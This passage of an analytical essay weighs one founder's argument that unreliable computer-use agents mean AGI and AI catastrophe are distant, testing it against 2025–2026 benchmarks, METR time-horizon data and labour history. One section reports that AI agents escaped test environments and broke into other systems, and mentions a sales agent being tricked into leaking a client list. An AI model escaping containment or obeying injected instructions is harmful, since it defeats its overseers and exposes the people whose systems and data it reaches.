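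Speed has improved too. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the 72.6% result took about 40 minutes per task, well under the human median. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the changes. The table may therefore understate what agents can do.

More steps do not necessarily help on these longer jobs. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of the tasks in full whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. *OSWorld2.0* traces the failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrives partway through, guessing when they should ask the user, and not checking their work, rather than to basic control of the screen. So by late 2026, the best agents had mostly overcome the tool-brain problems that had taken Kentauros so much effort, but many of the big-brain problems remained.

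The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. In the 2025 essay *Computer Use*, Yu Su estimated that many uses without human supervision require a rate of about 95% or more. By August 2026, the best agents were approaching that on OSWorld's short tasks but were still far below it on the long ones.

### Jeffries and Moravec's paradox

Jeffries has taken two positions on why computer use is hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In the November talk, Jeffries summarised it as the view that reasoning is easy for robots and perception is hard, and called it "just wrong". He said both were hard and that robots and self-driving cars had made more progress on perception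 than AI had made on reasoning. Six months later, the OSUniverse paper called GUI navigation "a classic example" of the paradox.

The two statements can be reconciled because the paper uses a looser version of the paradox, in which what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, without specifying which human skills are hard for machines. Su also calls computer use a modern case of the paradox, but argues that it involves much more than clicking and typing. A person at a screen plans, remembers and works out the program's hidden rules, often without noticing. On Su's account, office work feels easy because much of the reasoning is unconscious, which would let Jeffries keep both positions. But the paper does not draw this distinction, and lists reasoning, visual perception and precise action together as the sources of difficulty.

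Later results favour the looser version. Models learned to find buttons reliably before they learned to keep track of a long task, the reverse of what one would expect from Moravec's original contrast. But a gap remains between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% in partial credit on forms, bookings and other desk work.

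## From failing agents to doubts about near-term AGI and AI danger

Jeffries treated the failures his team saw as evidence about the future of AI. His essay opens by dismissing the idea that artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability, is about to arrive and will either give people "runaway superpowers" or kill them all. He disputed that such systems would come soon, but he did not think they were impossible. The essay's subtitle includes the phrase "A Blueprint for AGI", and he wanted agents that could work alongside people as partners.

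### The argument in steps

Jeffries never set the argument out formally. The version below combines the essay with the November talk and adds one premise that the conclusion needs.

| Step | Does Jeffries state it? |
|---|---|
| AI that transforms or endangers the world must act reliably on long, open-ended tasks | No |
| Agents go wrong five to twenty steps into such tasks | Yes, in the essay |
| They lack abilities such as common sense, which today's technology does not supply and tomorrow's probably won't either | Yes, though the diagnosis comes mainly from the talk and the forecast from the essay |
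| Superintelligence is therefore not near | Yes, in the essay |

Jeffries comes closest to stating the missing premise when he challenges anyone expecting AGI soon to try building an agent. The premise is hard to dispute for AGI, since a system that can't get through a week's work alone would hardly count as AGI. Applying it to danger requires a separate argument, which he doesn't give.

Jeffries also never said how long the "tomorrow" in his forecast lasts. He ended the talk by saying that developers were "slowly but surely" making their way to Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. He gave no date for AGI, so later events cannot refute his timeline outright, but they can show whether his reasons for expecting slow progress still hold.

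### How far agents get before they fail

Jeffries based his claim about five to twenty steps on practical experience rather than a count of trials, and it no longer describes the best agents. OSWorld 2.0's long computer tasks average 318 actions, and the best agent fully completes 44.3% of them. If every action carried the same risk, that would amount to roughly one fatal error per 400 actions, while Jeffries's claim implies one per eight to thirty actions.

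The evaluation group METR measures the same progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives public models time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, four months after Jeffries's talk. METR estimates that the figure now doubles about every 3.6 months. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

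These results weaken the claim about missing abilities. Developers achieved them with language models, reinforcement learning and better surrounding software, all of which Jeffries was using or recommending in 2024. Either ordinary training supplied some of the common sense he thought was missing, or agents can do a day's programming without it. He could still argue that the missing abilities matter for other kinds of work, but he could no longer cite failure at long tasks in general as evidence that agents lack them.

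### What a 50% success rate leaves out

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and an agent that fails half of them is far from a real agent in Jeffries's strict sense. If the risk of failure is constant, as Ord's half-life analysis assumes, a model with a time horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table illustrates the gap by applying this formula to METR's two figures, though nobody measured the lower rows.

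| Success rate required | Longest task with a 1-hour horizon | Longest task with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 27 hours |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 23 minutes |

By this estimate, the best public model would finish a 40-hour project about 36% of the time, and someone who needed 99% reliability could trust it with only 23 minutes of work. The true limit may be shorter than 23 minutes, because the horizons researchers measured at 80% success in 2025 were shorter than they would be if the risk of failure were constant.

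The same formula also limits how much this supports Jeffries's doubts. If the trend continues, demanding high reliability delays useful agents by a couple of years, not decades. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% shortens the longest task an agent can manage by a factor of 69, or about six doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a buyer who insists on 99% waits 22 months longer than one who accepts 50%. Agents would be able to complete a 40-hour project at 99% reliability about two years after METR's report.

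The trend might not continue. In *No, AI won’t take all the jobs. Here’s why*, an essay for the online magazine Freethink, Jeffries argued that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-curve and that AI would run into unexpected limits. That is a fair warning against extrapolating any trend indefinitely, but he gave no reason to think this one will flatten before agents can handle a month's work.

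### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy made a similar case in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him describing an agent as something like an employee or an intern. Karpathy said nobody used agents that way yet because "they just don't work". He complained that they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer and lacked continual learning, so people couldn't count on them to remember what they were told. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade. He also found coding agents unhelpful on his project nanochat because they kept mistaking its unusual code for the standard kind.

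Two months later, Karpathy was calling agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). Others noticed the change around the same time. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026) lists a "November inflection point", and Jeffries's newsletter issue about engineers who wrote very little code dates from about the same month.

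Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, but the words he quotes are about programming. Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for something closer to a digital employee, and he could welcome better coding tools without changing that estimate. Willison had pointed out in October that he and Karpathy defined "agent" differently, and that good coding agents already existed by Willison's looser definition. Even so, the episode shows a risk in Jeffries's method. Like Jeffries, Karpathy was reasoning from what went wrong when he used the tools, and his experience of using them for programming was out of date within weeks.

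### Clean and messy work

Programming comes with written instructions and results that a program can check. Much other work is messier because customers change their minds, colleagues know things nobody recorded, and results take months to judge.

Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed the evidence on AGI timelines in July 2026, accepted that models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. He was not entirely convinced that AGI was therefore close, because models still struggled with complex real-world work. He thought the best attempts to measure that gap were rather odd experiments, in which researchers had models run simulated vending machines, organise live events in a project called AI Village, or manage a real café and shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the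 four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Jeffries has a plausible explanation for the gap. He argued in the Freethink essay that people assume low-paid jobs are mindless, when these jobs involve hundreds or thousands of small decisions that workers make without noticing. His example was the fast-food chain Taco Bell, which was rethinking its AI drive-throughs after one customer crashed the system by ordering 18,000 waters.

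But the gap has at least two possible causes, which imply different timelines. Developers may have given models less practice at messy work because it is harder to score. If so, the gap should narrow as they find ways to score it, and METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score tasks is an early sign of this. Or messy work may need an ability that more training of the current kind won't produce, as Jeffries believed. The results from the café and the vending machines can't yet distinguish between these causes, because a model would fail at first in either case. A better test would be whether success at one messy job carries over to another the model wasn't trained for.

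### Whether only reliable agents are dangerous

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

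Like Jeffries, METR reasons that the systems cannot yet do enough to be catastrophically dangerous. Its reasoning supports his view for 2024 and, with less confidence, for mid-2026. But this argument weakens as the models improve, and METR was measuring rapid improvement only a month later.

Unreliable agents can also do harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. An attacker, unlike an office worker, may need to succeed only once. If an agent's attack works 5% of the time and it can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, though, and failed ones may alert the defenders. A worldwide catastrophe would probably take a long series of successes, so Jeffries's unstated premise is more plausible for the most serious dangers than for lesser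 ones.

In his Freethink essay, Jeffries himself warns that an unreliable agent's mistake can drain a bank account or kill a patient, and that an outsider could trick a sales agent into sending out the company's client list. He meant these examples as reasons for companies to keep people in charge of the machines. That oversight protects the public only if companies recognise the risk and are willing to pay for the checking.

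He also worried about governments. Near the end of the November talk he said the open-source community could get ahead of the large labs in some areas, as long as "AI doomers" did not restrict everyone else's models while governments kept "unfettered war machines and surveillance bots". "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Kentauros had an obvious interest in avoiding such restrictions, since it built its clicking tools on models that anyone could download. The worry about unequal access is reasonable whether AGI is near or far. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only reliable, general agents are dangerous, because a government could use AI for surveillance without an agent that can work unaided for a week.

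### The argument from past fears

Jeffries was also calm for a reason unrelated to how well agents perform. He told his host in November that people had worried about losing all the jobs since the invention of stone tools, and he put the chance of robots taking them all at "pretty close to zero". People always reply that this time is different, he said, but it never is. He was equally dismissive of predictions about the end of the world.

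Jeffries has good historical examples to draw on when he discusses employment. Econlib's *AI Won't Kill Work, It Will Reinvent It* cites Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work*, which suggested that machines could eventually eliminate as many as two-thirds of all jobs. Machines did take over many of the jobs Rifkin had in mind, but new jobs appeared and lasting mass unemployment did not follow. Jeffries's own example is the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks therefore opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time handling cash and more time selling services.

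These cases show how people kept their jobs. Jeffries quotes the economist David Autor, who argued that computers took over routine tasks and made people's problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. That explanation depends on people remaining better at something employers need, and AGI, by definition, would match them at those things too. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, a newsletter issue, treats a mistaken 1964 memorandum as a cautionary tale about forecasting but adds that "this time really could be different".

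In the Freethink essay, Jeffries argues that even with AGI, chips and electricity would still cost money and people would still choose to pay human barbers, therapists and tutors. This is a good reason to expect some jobs to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect enough jobs for everyone.

The historical argument is even weaker for catastrophes that would end civilisation. Only a surviving civilisation can look back on such predictions, so it will always find that they failed. Those failures are therefore little evidence of whether the risk was tiny or people were lucky.

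Jeffries also argued that people notice dramatic threats and miss ordinary ones. He said OpenAI worried a lot about political manipulation before it released ChatGPT but didn't think about spammers, who became one of its biggest problems. Likewise, people fear terrorism more than smoking or a poor diet, which kill far more people. This is a sound point about what people pay attention to, but it also counts against his own confidence. If people are as bad at foreseeing dangers as he says, they could miss a serious one as easily as they imagine a false one.

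The host asked whether incredibly intelligent agents would change the calculation. Jeffries answered that nobody had such agents yet, and "maybe when they arrive, then we can think about it". The main objection is that preparation may take longer than the warning allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses which problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help, and treats windows of opportunity that close early as a separate concern. The warning could be short, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the task length agents can manage grows about tenfold in a year. If a safeguard takes two years to develop and adopt, somebody has to start on it when agents can manage only a hundredth of the task length it is meant for.

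Jeffries could answer that acting early also does harm. *Technophobia has a body count*, another of his opinion pieces on Freethink, is introduced with the charge that activists ignore the benefits people lose when they go without a technology. The objection has force against a ban on useful models, but much less against testing and monitoring, which would do relatively little harm if progress turned out to be slow.

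### His statements since mid-2025

In 2024 Jeffries stressed what agents could not do, but in the Freethink essay, dated 12 September 2025 by a citation in *AI Can Only Steal Your Job If You Tell It How* (2025), he stressed the work that remains for people even when agents do a lot: describing the problem clearly, repeating attempts an unpredictable number of times, and verifying the result. He wrote that verification was the hardest because only somebody already good at the job can tell whether the machine has done it well.

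Jeffries quoted the programmer Victor Taelin, who had a working prototype after about three days in which he wrote no more than 1% of the code and spent 95% of the time playing games. Taelin still had to step in every 30 minutes, and thought that the AI would not have got past the first module otherwise. Willison's notes from April 2026, which list testing as the new bottleneck in software, support Jeffries here. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 was current, similarly observes that coding agents had come to meet some definitions of AGI, yet the world was "mostly unchanged". But models can improve quickly even if adoption is slow, so this evidence supports Jeffries's view of the job market more than his doubts about AGI.

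His argument about cost is less convincing. Three engineers at his company were using coding models on subscriptions that cost $600 a month. The same usage would have cost about $8,000 at the model developers' pay-as-you-go prices. He predicted that a digital worker running day and night would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a month. But a month has about 730 hours, so even the highest figure comes to about $27 an hour. Whether that is expensive depends mostly on how much of the output is usable, and therefore on how reliable the agent is.

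The essay also calls it a fallacy that AI will ever do everything people do "perfectly". AGI requires only performance comparable to a person's, not perfection, and Jeffries says in the same passage that people are imperfect too. The more expansive *A memo from the future*, apparently from late 2025, imagines a 2069 in which many people have computers in their heads and one-person companies employ teams of AI agents, and it looks forward to superintelligent systems running on living human neurons. 2069 is the story's setting, not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

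Others in the field had moved much further by then or soon after. In October 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity", a name for runaway technological change driven by AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has a stake in that view, as Jeffries had in his. Jeffries does not appear to have publicly revised his timeline by December 2026. His latest traceable dated statement about AGI is the Freethink essay of September 2025.
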